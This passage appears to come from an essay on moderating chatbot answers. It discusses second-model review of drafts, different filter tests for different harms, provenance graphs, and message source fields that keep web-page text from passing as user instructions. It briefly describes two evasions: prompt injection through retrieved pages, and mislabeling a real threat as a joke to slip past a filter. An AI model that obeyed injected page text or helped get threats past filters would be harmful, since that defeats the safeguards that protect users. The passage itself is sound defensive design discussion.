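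A chatbot's answer can't wait for a human reviewer, but a second model can read the conversation and judge the draft within seconds. Models sometimes use context badly, though, as Claude Haiku did when given the parent comment. Unlike a platform, a chatbot is still writing the text, so it can also revise it. It can explain a slogan that the draft quotes without comment, and label or remove a joke that the draft offers as a remedy.

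A harm filter should use different tests for different harms. For weapon recipes and private addresses, it should detect the information in any wording and give little weight to the stated purpose. For threats, slurs and hate speech, it should use the words only to select texts for closer review. For advice, it should consider what the user asked and what could happen if they followed the answer, because dangerous advice may contain no suspicious words.

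### Labels that travel with the text

Contextual review works better when the text comes with its context. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, worries that machine-written text obscures who meant what, and proposes "hybrid authorship graphs", networks that record how people, models and texts are connected. Such a graph would link the chatbot's sentence about homeowners to the model that wrote it, to any page the model had retrieved, and through that page to DampDave. It could not trace a memorized joke to its source unless developers had also tracked sources during training, as in the experiments with source labels.

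People can forge labels, as the imitation of Le Point's branding shows, so it matters who attaches them. In OpenAI's conversation format, every message has a field that identifies its source, such as the user, the business or a search tool. The application fills in this field, and the model can't change it. Text from a web page therefore can't become a user instruction just because someone wrote it to look like one. A forum could protect a joke badge in the same way, by storing it in a separate field that the forum's software fills in and that search systems copy along with the post.

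The source field records which channel a text came through, but people would still have to decide whether the writer meant it. Someone also has to apply the joke badge, and a prankster could put it on a real threat to get it past a filter. A reviewer should therefore treat the badge as evidence about what DampDave was doing, and judge separately what the chatbot does with his words.
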